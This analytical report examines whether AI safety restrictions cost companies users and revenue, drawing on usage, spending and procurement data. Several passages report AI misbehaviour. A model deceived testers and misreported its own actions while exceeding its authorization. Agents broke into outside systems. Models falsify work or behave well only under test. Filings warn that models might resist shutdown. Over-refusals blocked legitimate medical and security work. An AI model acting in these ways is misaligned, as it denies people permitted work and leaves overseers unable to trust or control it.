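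Website visits would be a better outcome to measure, because teenagers visited so often. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* cites about 184 million visits a month around the time of the ban. Younger users each visited about 26 times a month, compared with 13 for ChatGPT's users, so losing them would reduce visits proportionally more than it would reduce the number of users. A later count from the same tracking company, and one for a site such as a fan-fiction archive, would allow at least a crude estimate of the ban's effect.

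Even then, the estimate would describe a partly enforced ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, says teenagers could easily sign up with a false age and reports anecdotally that they were still getting in. A 16-year-old who made a new account as an adult would appear in the company's records as one lost teenager and one new adult. The company also gave teenagers a replacement called "Stories", in which they choose characters and make decisions in a structured plot, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*. Someone who opened Stories once a week instead of chatting every evening would still count as a monthly user.

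Character.ai filed for bankruptcy less than a year after the ban, which may have contributed. The company's statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and the ban could fall under any of these. The best rival explanation is the cost of computing, which rises with every conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, according to 杨, or about $7 million a month. If it still had 20 million monthly users, each cost about 35 cents a month to serve and brought in about 12 cents from advertising.

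Subscriptions narrow that gap, but fewer than 1 percent of users paid for one. Teenagers who chatted for hours and paid nothing were probably among the most expensive users to keep, so the ban may have reduced the company's losses. But a smaller audience may also have made the company harder to sell. None of 28 potential buyers wanted to take over the whole business.

The lawsuits make the cause especially hard to isolate, because they encouraged the company to add safeguards and could have scared off investors and parents even if it had added none. The company also lost its founders to Google in 2024, and its chief executive and about 65 technical employees to Disney shortly before the bankruptcy. We can conclude from the numbers only that the ban didn't stop advertising revenue from growing, so we can't tell how many people left because of the ban.

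### Why "users left because of refusals" is hard to prove

People often cite three other episodes in arguments about safeguards, but the public evidence on them is mostly complaints or figures from a single date.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warm manner, with GPT-5. Users protested, and did so again when OpenAI began sending some sensitive chats to other models. Replacing GPT-4o changed the chatbot's personality and abilities as well as its safeguards, so no one could tell from cancellations alone which of those changes users disliked. Claude 2.1 had a reputation for refusing too often. Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024, refused less but was also a much better model, so any increase in users could have come from either improvement.

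Grok is the most interesting of the three because xAI first offered permissive image and companion features and later restricted some of them. Zou's June 2026 survey found that 19.9 percent of American AI users had used Grok in the past month and 1.8 percent relied on it as their main assistant. Without a matching survey from before the changes, we can't tell from these figures whether permissiveness attracted users or restrictions drove them away. The figures do suggest that permissiveness hadn't made Grok the main assistant for many people.

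Complaints are a poor substitute for such figures because the people who complain are unrepresentative. If 5,000 users with strong views protest online, they make up 0.025 percent of a service with 20 million users. The rest may be content or may have left without complaining, and some protesters may keep paying.

Complaints can show what people object to. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on AI companions, includes users' accounts of age restrictions. Some supported stronger protection, including blocks on sexual material, but objected to losing emotional and creative support all at once. Some wanted time to adjust, and others worried about the privacy of age checks. Reporting only that users oppose the safeguard would leave out most of this. Because some objected to the sudden change, a company could keep the safeguard and lose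 fewer users by introducing it more gradually.

Some services survey people who cancel, which gives companies better evidence, but they rarely publish the results. The answers can also be misleading. Someone who ticks "too many refusals" may have stayed for a year despite the refusals and left when a cheaper rival appeared. Others will choose "too expensive" because it is less embarrassing than explaining what the chatbot wouldn't write.

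Any count of cancellations also misses some losses, because people who use several models (multihoming) can move work from one to another without cancelling. About 60 percent of the OpenRouter accounts that Borri and colleagues studied had used at least two models. (Their more prominent figure, 70 percent using at least two "providers", seems to count the companies that host models, since nobody can use models from two developers without using two models.) In Zou's survey, about 43 percent of users deliberately sent different tasks to different assistants. Applications switch less, with only about 36 percent using more than one model in the latest month.

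Public controversies also make attribution harder. Consumers who reacted to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, may have been responding to the politics rather than to what the model would or wouldn't do for them.

### What usage data show about role play

Role play, which ranges from fantasy adventures to sexual conversation, is the largest ordinary use that safeguards often interfere with. The best public data come from OpenRouter, which records how many tokens each model handles. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, studied more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the year to November 2025. Role play made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open-weight models handled, compared with 15 to 20 percent for programming.

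Most of this role-play probably isn't pornography. Nearly 60 percent of role-play tokens carried a label for role-playing games, 15.6 percent a label for writers' resources and 15.4 percent a label for adult content. The true share of sexual content may be higher, because the classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which might describe only the setting and characters. It also samples only users who agree to share data in return for a discount, and people with the most private conversations have good reason to refuse.

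Across all models, role play had a much smaller share, at 9.7 percent of classified tokens in the data that Zhang and colleagues collected from May 2025 to October 2026. Programming accounted for 50.7 percent. The lower role-play figure is compatible with the higher one because closed models are used heavily for programming, and programming grew enormously. If 15.4 percent of role play was still adult content, adult role play made up about 1.5 percent of all classified tokens.

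Closed models' share of role play also fell, from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent by late that year. The share rose from 22 to 43 percent for Western open-weight models and from 8 to about 15 percent for Chinese ones. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract role players partly because content filters constrain them less.

This is the best numerical evidence that permissiveness attracts users, but it fails most steps of the before-and-after method. No single change in closed models' safeguards coincided with the start of the decline. Several good, cheap open-weight models came out during those months, and price matters to people who chat for hours. Few of the role players can have moved to uncensored models, because OpenRouter offered hardly any at the time. They mostly moved to ordinary open-weight models, some of which refuse very little. The data can't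 separate the effect of fewer refusals from the effect of lower prices.

OpenRouter isn't typical of the whole market. It handles about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens, and its customers are disproportionately developers who like to switch models. Its data leave out conversations on ChatGPT's own website and with models that people run at home.

### Why tokens, users and revenue rank role play differently

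Tokens make role play look enormous. One reason is that a chatbot usually has to reread the whole conversation before each reply. Suppose a story has 50 exchanges and each adds 400 tokens. The finished story is 20,000 tokens long, but the model processes 400 tokens for the first exchange, 800 for the second and so on, which adds up to 510,000. A user who asks one short question may need a few hundred. Counting tokens therefore gives one devoted storyteller the weight of a thousand casual users. (Programming gets a similar boost, because models reread long files of code.)

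Revenue looks quite different because role players tend to use cheap models. Aubakirova and colleagues place role play among the uses with high volume and a cost at or below the median of $0.73 per million tokens. Borri and colleagues show how much this matters for open-weight models in general. In one week of April 2026, these models had the following shares of OpenRouter's business:

| Measure | Open-weight models | Closed models |
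|---|---|---|
| Requests | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| Tokens | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Dollars | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Open-weight models earned about a fifth as much per token as closed models. Measuring the market in tokens would make open-weight models' share look three times as large as it is in dollars.

Counting users can mislead just as badly, since many of them pay nothing. Sacra estimates that Replika, a companion app that sells only subscriptions, earns $24 million to $30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users, or $12 to $15 per user. In mid-2025, Character.AI earned about the same total from ten times as many users, or $1.50 each. Venice's reported figures imply about $23 per user, though many of its customers don't use it for role play.

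Character.AI had ten times as many users as Replika but about the same revenue. The relevant figure for a developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost is revenue minus the cost of serving the users, which was negative for Character.AI. Role players do seem loyal, since a leading model's share of role play takes about 29 weeks to halve, compared with 9 weeks for programming. That loyalty adds to their value, but it is worth little to a company that loses money on each conversation.

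### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, which could have served some of this demand directly. TechSpot reports that the launch was due in the first quarter of 2026 and contrasts ChatGPT's caution with Grok's "Spicy" mode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected.

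When OpenAI announced a delay to ChatGPT's adult mode, a spokesperson said that the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, and that it still believed in treating adults like adults (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). By late March, the company wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). Critics feared that users would form unhealthy attachments and that minors would see sexual content, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, which also mentions that Grok was used to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children.

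In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that ChatGPT's adult-content option had no launch date but had not been cancelled. ChatGPT could discuss sex education and relationships but still refused explicit material.

The decision reveals something about the net value that OpenAI expected from the feature, which is roughly

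net value = extra revenue − running costs − expected losses from harm − value of the work it would displace

When a company leaves demand unserved, that doesn't show the demand is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adult mode would bring in $500 million a year and cost $200 million to run. It would also carry a 5 percent chance of a scandal costing $4 billion, an expected loss of $200 million, and take engineers away from work worth $150 million. The net value would be −$50 million, so a sensible company would decline to offer the mode despite the $500 million customers were ready to spend.

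OpenAI's choice could also reflect motives other than profit, since staff who objected on moral grounds may have been willing to give up revenue. The investors' objections are better evidence of whether an adult mode would have been profitable, because investors would have shared in the profits. *OpenAI Shelves ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Indefinitely Ahead of Potential IPO*, a secondary account, says investors saw a risk to the company's reputation with limited business upside. Character.AI's revenue of $1.50 per user makes that view plausible, though ChatGPT already had many paying subscribers and could have used an adult mode to keep them.

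The timing suggests that competing priorities mattered too. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week and gave a similar reason.

Another company could reasonably make the opposite choice. A small specialist has less reputation to lose and no large group of schoolchildren on the same service. For ChatGPT, separating adults from teenagers is a large part of the difficulty. OpenAI began introducing software that predicts users' ages in January 2026, but if a service had 50 million teenage users and its check missed 1 percent of them, half a million could reach the adult version. In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called even ChatGPT's version for teenagers an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

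OpenAI apparently expected the alignment tax for this one safeguard to be negative, or at least too small to be worth recovering in 2026. Better age checks could change that judgement by reducing the expected losses, even if customers wanted the same things. OpenAI could then find it profitable to serve demand that it now turns away.

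## Reading what companies require when they buy AI

Some developers now earn far more from businesses than from consumers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by use. Organisations also leave better records than consumers do, because they write down what they want in questionnaires, tenders and contracts, and outsiders can study some of their payments.

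### How an organisation buys a model

Suppose a health insurer wants a model to summarise medical claims. Its security team will probably start by sending the developer a questionnaire asking where it stores conversations, how long it keeps them and who can read them. The team will also ask for certifications and audit reports, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company protects data. It may test whether the model resists malicious instructions, because a claimant could hide a line in a document telling the model to approve the claim.

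The insurer's lawyers then check the rules for its sector. In the United States, the developer must accept duties under health-privacy law before it receives any patient records. The lawyers also negotiate indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses, for example if somebody sues over copyright in the model's output.

Next, the claims department tries the model on a few hundred old cases and counts mistakes, invented facts and refusals. If the trial goes well, the two sides sign a contract. After that, the insurer monitors the model through audit logs, which record who asked for what and what the model did. A small company paying by credit card may skip everything except the trial.

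| Stage | Typical requirements | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | Limits on data storage, certifications, resistance to malicious instructions | Very little |
| Legal review | Compliance with sector rules, indemnities | Very little |
| Trial | Accuracy, few wrongful refusals, acceptable cost | An occasional published test |
| Contract | Price, no training on the buyer's data, notice before the model changes | Some government contracts and tenders |
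| Monitoring | Audit logs, prompt reports of incidents | Payments, renewals and cancellations |

Most of these requirements protect the buyer and its customers. An insurer that requires audit logs wants to be able to explain a wrong decision to a regulator. It may have no opinion on whether the same model would help a stranger make a bomb, so a long list of safety requirements doesn't show that a company would pay for every kind of safeguard.

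### Ranking the evidence

Spending records are the most reliable evidence, because the buyer has given up money. Contracts and tenders come next, because they bind the parties. However, some clauses are boilerplate, and a requirement that every bidder meets has no effect on who wins. Surveys of buyers are weaker, since answering commits the respondent to nothing and the respondent may not make the purchasing decision, and vendors' claims are the weakest.

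Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, reports the company's revenue and offers an explanation of why customers buy Claude. The revenue figures are stronger evidence because they are financial records, which a company can be punished for misstating, while the explanation is a vendor's claim about its own product.

Payment records are the most reliable evidence, but they reveal the least about motives. A payment to Anthropic proves that a firm bought Claude, but the firm could have chosen it for its safety, for its programming ability or because a salesperson was persuasive.

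Public tenders are more explicit. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial models on the agencies' non-public data without consent. In December, the office told them to require that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy and documentation. The European Union's model contract clauses for public buyers, updated in March 2025, cover risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The clauses are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

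These rules list what a public buyer should ask for, but not how much it would pay for it. Bidders' scores would be more useful. If a city gave safeguards 10 points out of 100 and a cheaper bidder lost by 4 points because of weak safeguards, a researcher could work out how much more the city had agreed to pay for stronger ones. Agencies seldom publish scores in that much detail.

Investors produce many of the surveys that ask companies how they choose a model. Menlo Ventures, which has a large stake in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024 about why they switched models. "Security and safety considerations" came first at 46 percent, followed by price at 44 and performance at 42. The three are effectively tied, because the margin of error is at least 4 points. The phrase "security and safety" also covers both preventing data leaks and refusing harmful requests, and a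 company could want the first without caring about the second.

In mid-2025 Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders and concluded that performance drove switching, although only 11 percent had changed vendors in the past year. Because Menlo is an investor, its survey is best treated as a lead to check against other evidence. If performance drives switching, spending should shift to a better model soon after it appears, and researchers can test that with payment records.

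Anthropic's marketing mostly appeals to the buyer's interests. In an information sheet for businesses, Anthropic promises that its safety work will mean fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. The sheet also quotes a product manager at the software company GitLab, who praised Claude for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". Anthropic chose this testimonial, so it shows only that at least one customer valued avoiding such behaviour.

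### What the spending records show

The best public data on spending come from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 businesses. Every month it publishes the share of these businesses that paid each AI developer. The figures below start with Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* and end with *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), an update by the company's lead economist.

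| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 (new method) | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| August 2026 (new method) | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 (new method) | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Ramp changed how it tracks vendors soon afterwards, as it explains in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, so some of the jump between April and June is probably due to the change. Anthropic gained 20 points in the six months to April under the old method, and only 2.4 in the four months after June under the new one.

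Ramp's customers aren't typical of all businesses. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, notes that they skew towards technology companies and don't include large companies that manage their spending through other providers. The data also undercount Google, because many firms get its Gemini models in a wider software package. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but it appears to use Ramp's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

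The shares are percentages of firms, but a few firms spend most of the money. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. The top 1 percent spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months. Anthropic's revenue therefore depends more on the preferences of these large customers than on those of its roughly 40 million smaller ones.

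Kahn reports that many of these customers can also cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than the $17.0 billion it earned in that quarter. Most of its income therefore depends on customers continuing to choose Claude, so their payments are good evidence of what they currently prefer.

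But many firms that buy Claude also buy ChatGPT. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52 percent of firms that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both, and that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor.

### Does safety sell?

Anthropic's strong reputation for safety may be why it now leads in business adoption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses want. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic gives investors a similar explanation, saying that Claude is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty.

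Some spending data fit this story. Early in 2026 Anthropic won about 70 percent of contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* notes that OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, was cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Code and about as good, so performance alone probably didn't decide these contests. Kharazian suggests that Claude had become fashionable, helped by a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense.

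The next month the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk, and adoption rose by another 6.3 points, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*. Some buyers may have admired the company for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but much of the growth could have come from Claude Code, since adoption had already risen by a record 4.9 points in February.

The evidence that programming drove the purchases is stronger. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Rijo reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each office worker who uses Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding. In Zou's survey of individual users, Claude was the main assistant for 33 percent of coding tasks but for only 7 percent of users overall.

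Differences between industries also suggest that a reputation for safety is not the main reason companies choose Anthropic. In March, Anthropic led OpenAI in software and information (63 to 54 percent), finance (52 to 46) and professional services (47 to 44), while OpenAI led in every other sector, including health care. If safety were the main reason, Anthropic should have done especially well in health care, where mistakes are dangerous and relatively few employees write code. Anthropic's lead in finance is harder to interpret because banks face strict rules and also employ many programmers.

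Zou's data on trust also fit poorly with the safety explanation. People who had used both Claude and ChatGPT ranked Claude as more trustworthy by 59 to 41. But among people who had heard of Claude and not used it, only 41 percent put it among their three most trusted assistants. The equivalent figures were 54 percent for ChatGPT and 60 percent for Gemini. If Claude's reputation were attracting new customers, it should show up among people who haven't used it yet. Claude seems to earn trust through use, or else people who already trust it are more likely to try it.

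An incident in July 2026 provides rough evidence on whether a safety failure drives businesses away. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but OpenAI's share of Ramp's businesses still rose from 39.5 percent in June to 39.8 percent in August and 40.6 percent in October. These figures show no mass departure, though some customers may have spent less without leaving, and the share might have grown faster without the break-in.

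SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, grew faster than any other developer in October, gaining 2.2 points to reach 6.3 percent. An earlier Grok model refused far fewer requests than its main rivals in the test that Teknium and colleagues built. Kharazian attributes the growth to the company's progress in coding, so it is weak evidence that businesses want permissiveness. But it does suggest that a developer can grow quickly without a reputation for caution.

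Demand for a coding tool probably explains most of Anthropic's rise, but not why so many firms preferred Claude Code to a cheaper rival. Safety may still decide the choice between closely matched models, and a model that leaked data or made up test results would have trouble passing a security review, however well it programmed.

Three kinds of evidence could better distinguish between the explanations. The easiest would be each developer's share of spending by department. If Anthropic had 60 percent of engineering budgets but 30 percent of legal and customer-service budgets, coding would probably be the attraction. If it had 60 percent of each, coding couldn't be the whole reason. Ramp began tracking departments in its November update, so it may be able to make this comparison.

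The timing of a change in sales could also help show whether safety or performance caused it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Kharazian wrote that developers were increasingly choosing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Claude Fable 5 had disappointed. A company's reputation for safety seldom changes much in three months, so performance is the likelier explanation for the slowdown, although Mowshowitz mentions claims that usage also dips in the summer.

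A choice experiment with corporate buyers would be the most direct test. Researchers could show buyers pairs of models with the same programming score but different prices, incident records and outside safety audit results. They should recruit both the people who approve purchases and the engineers who request them, because the two groups may want different things.

### What buyers notice and what they miss

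Businesses have good reasons to pay for reliability, predictability, compliance and brand protection. If a retailer's chatbot insults a customer or invents a refund policy, the retailer loses money and knows the chatbot caused the loss. These priorities overlap with some of safety researchers' concerns.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the overlap. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 to power ChatGPT and Codex, and it was meant to need less human help than its predecessor. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in testing and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

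Both faults would harm a business. If asked to fix a bug in a shop's search page, such a model might also rewrite the payment system without permission, then report that every test passed when it had run only half of them. Safety researchers worry about the same behaviour because a more capable system that exceeded its authority and hid the fact could do far more damage.

The cancellation doesn't prove that customers demanded a safer model. OpenAI had other reasons for caution after the break-ins at Hugging Face and, earlier, at Australia's Medicare portal, and some customers would have welcomed a less lazy model. Any immediate loss from the cancellation was too small to see in Ramp's data, where spending on OpenAI's tokens rose by 2.1 percent in October and spending on Anthropic's rose by 0.5 percent. A successful launch might have raised OpenAI's figure further.

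OpenAI found these faults before any customer could. A buyer's own trial is much less likely to detect rare or hidden misbehaviour. If a model falsifies its work once in 10,000 tasks, the chance that a 500-task trial contains no examples is

(1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 95%

An insurer that ran a million claims a year through the model would still get about 100 false reports. Even a perfect trial of 500 tasks can't rule out a 0.6 percent failure rate with 95 percent confidence. A model that behaved well only when its input looked like a test would be even harder to catch, because more testing of the same kind wouldn't help.

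Buyers also have little reason to pay for safeguards against catastrophic misuse by others, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the sale. Customers' security questionnaires don't put a monetary value on that harm. Nolan found a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Sacra, Anthropic also warns that models might conceal information or resist being shut down, and that the damages could exceed its insurance.

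The alignment tax is therefore likely to differ between safeguards. Customers will help pay for models that report honestly and stay within instructions, at least when they can check that the models do so. Developers will have to fund protection against harms that are rare, hidden or borne by the public another way, or regulators will have to require it.

### When safeguards cost the buyer money

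Some businesses lose money because a model refuses legitimate work. A model may refuse to summarize a suicide attempt for a hospital, describe violent evidence for a prosecutor, or help a biologist with a protein from a dangerous microbe, because these requests can resemble harmful ones.

The direct cost is roughly

extra cost = number of requests × refusal rate × cost of handling a refusal

Suppose the insurer sends 100,000 claims a month and pays $5,000 for the model. If the model refuses 0.5 percent of them and a clerk spends $4 worth of time on each refusal, the extra cost is $2,000, or 40 percent of what the insurer pays for the model. At a refusal rate of 5 percent, the extra cost would be $20,000. At that higher rate, the insurer would save money by switching to a rival that charged twice as much and refused a tenth as often.

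In content moderation, a low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate on abusive posts, which are the ones a website buys the model to find. If 2 percent of a website's posts are abusive and the model refuses to read a tenth of those, it refuses only 0.2 percent of all posts.

A model update can also introduce refusals into a product that used to work. The Register reported in May 2025 that an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had broken an app for survivors of sexual assault. The model began refusing to process their accounts of the assaults, even though the app's developer had turned off the adjustable filters. A contract that required notice before a model changed would have given the developer time to test the update.

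It is hard to tell how common such losses are. Current models rarely refuse harmless requests, so false refusals are probably a small nuisance for most companies. But they can make a product useless for a biology company whose questions keep triggering the model's filters. Sacra notes that Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, to vetted customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

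Safeguards can conflict with a buyer's requirements even when the model refuses nothing. Сизов reports that Anthropic annoyed some users by telling them it had to keep their Fable data for 30 days. Keeping data makes misuse easier to investigate, but many security teams want the developer to keep nothing. Kharazian blamed Fable 5's poor adoption on both its price and the retention rules, which he attributed to regulators. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each contributed.

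Price matters to businesses. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, a chief executive who called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open-source models were as good. Kharazian describes firms that have made cheaper models the default for all their staff in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. These models, such as Claude Sonnet, often come from the same developers as the more expensive ones, so firms can save money without giving up safeguards.

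Few businesses have moved to open-weight models. Ramp estimates their use from payments to platforms that host many developers' models. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 5.8 percent of firms that paid for AI used such a platform in June 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January. By the August update, the share was 6.4 percent of firms that paid for AI, or 3.6 percent of all firms. The estimate includes firms that use these platforms for closed models, and it misses firms that run open-weight models on their own computers.

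The firms that use these platforms are mostly heavy users of AI adding another supplier. They spent a median of $248 per employee in June, about 23 times as much as the median firm that pays for AI, and 96.4 percent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cost and control are enough to explain most of this demand. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its own model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. American hosts offer the newer Kimi K3 with a promise to keep no data. A company that chooses Kimi for that promise wants stricter data handling than some closed models provide, so counting it as a buyer who wants fewer safeguards would misstate its motive.

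EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's published estimate that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted or closed their accounts. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink.

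This is a rare dollar estimate of what enforcing usage rules could cost a developer, but it doesn't measure demand for harmful content. It includes customers who broke commercial terms, which a business could do without asking for anything dangerous, and it leaves out violations Anthropic hasn't detected. Enforcement could also cost less than the estimate, since some of these customers may start following the rules and others may come back under new accounts.

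## Assessing security and defence buyers who ask for fewer restrictions

Some professional buyers openly ask developers to relax their rules. Security teams want models that will write attack code, and the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. Four questions help to separate these kinds of demand:

- What does the safeguard block, and how? A developer can adjust an oversensitive filter by itself, but a contract clause changes only if both sides agree.
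- Is the use lawful? If it isn't, most developers would turn the buyer away at any price.
- Would verified access satisfy the buyer? If so, the developer can keep the sale without weakening the safeguard for everyone else.
- Did the buyer switch after a refusal? Complaining is free, but moving to another supplier takes time and money.

### Why defenders' requests resemble attacks

The surest way for a security team to check that it has patched a flaw in its website is to attack the site with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The team and a criminal would ask a model for this exploit in much the same words. The main difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which a model usually can't check.

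OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, popular software for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a user OpenAI had verified, it built a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit to test on it. When the user asked to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declined. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more strictly vetted customers, complied.

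Security workers have complained that safeguards block legitimate work. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) described a researcher who hit the same error in several sessions of exploit development with Claude. If Claude's filter flagged something earlier in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again. A count of blocked messages would understate the lost work, because one block can waste hours. Anthropic acknowledged that its new protections might flag some legitimate defensive work. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) reports that standard protections can also block malware analysis, incident response and checks on patches.

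These reports don't give the rate at which models block authorised requests. The nearest figure comes from Vals AI's tests, in which Fable 5 refused almost every biology and cybersecurity question, but those weren't real requests, and Fable 5's filters were unusually strict. Researchers could get a better estimate by collecting real requests from people who can prove they had permission and measuring the share that the ordinary version of a model blocks. Taking requests only from members of vetted programmes could overstate the rate, because the people whose work gets blocked most have the most reason to join.

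### How vetted access works

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their safeguards for security workers who prove who they are and describe their work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access. OpenAI has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which replaced the levels in the React example.

| Level | Who can apply | Intended work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individual approval covers one person |
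| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
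| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Some requests stay off limits at every level. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns that approved members may still get refusals for permitted work. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

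Applicants give up time and privacy to get fewer refusals. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its software's keys at least every seven days. Anthropic also keeps members' data to look for misuse, unless the organisation has an exemption. A team that accepts these terms presumably values fewer interruptions more than what it gives up, so its application is a revealed preference even if it pays nothing extra.

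There is little public evidence on how many people have applied. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* named 17 companies that had signed up to support its programme, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Cisco. Signing up doesn't show how much any of them used it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports OpenAI's plan to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but doesn't count members. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks and says reviews currently take longer because of high demand, though the delay could also mean that it has few reviewers.

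The process is quick for some people. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. It says the block was right and suggests that published work and ties to a known organisation helped the researcher get approved. A beginner with neither might wait longer.

BreachLock, a company that tests other firms' security, publicised its acceptance into Anthropic's programme in July 2026. It evidently expected Anthropic's vetting to impress customers, so at least one seller of attack testing treats the restriction as a commercial advantage.

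Other security workers dislike the arrangement. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares it to the checks that banks run on customers, in which unusual behaviour draws extra scrutiny. Such checks are hard to apply to professional attackers, because their normal work involves unusual behaviour. Helton also couldn't tell whether Anthropic's motive was safety or protection from lawsuits.

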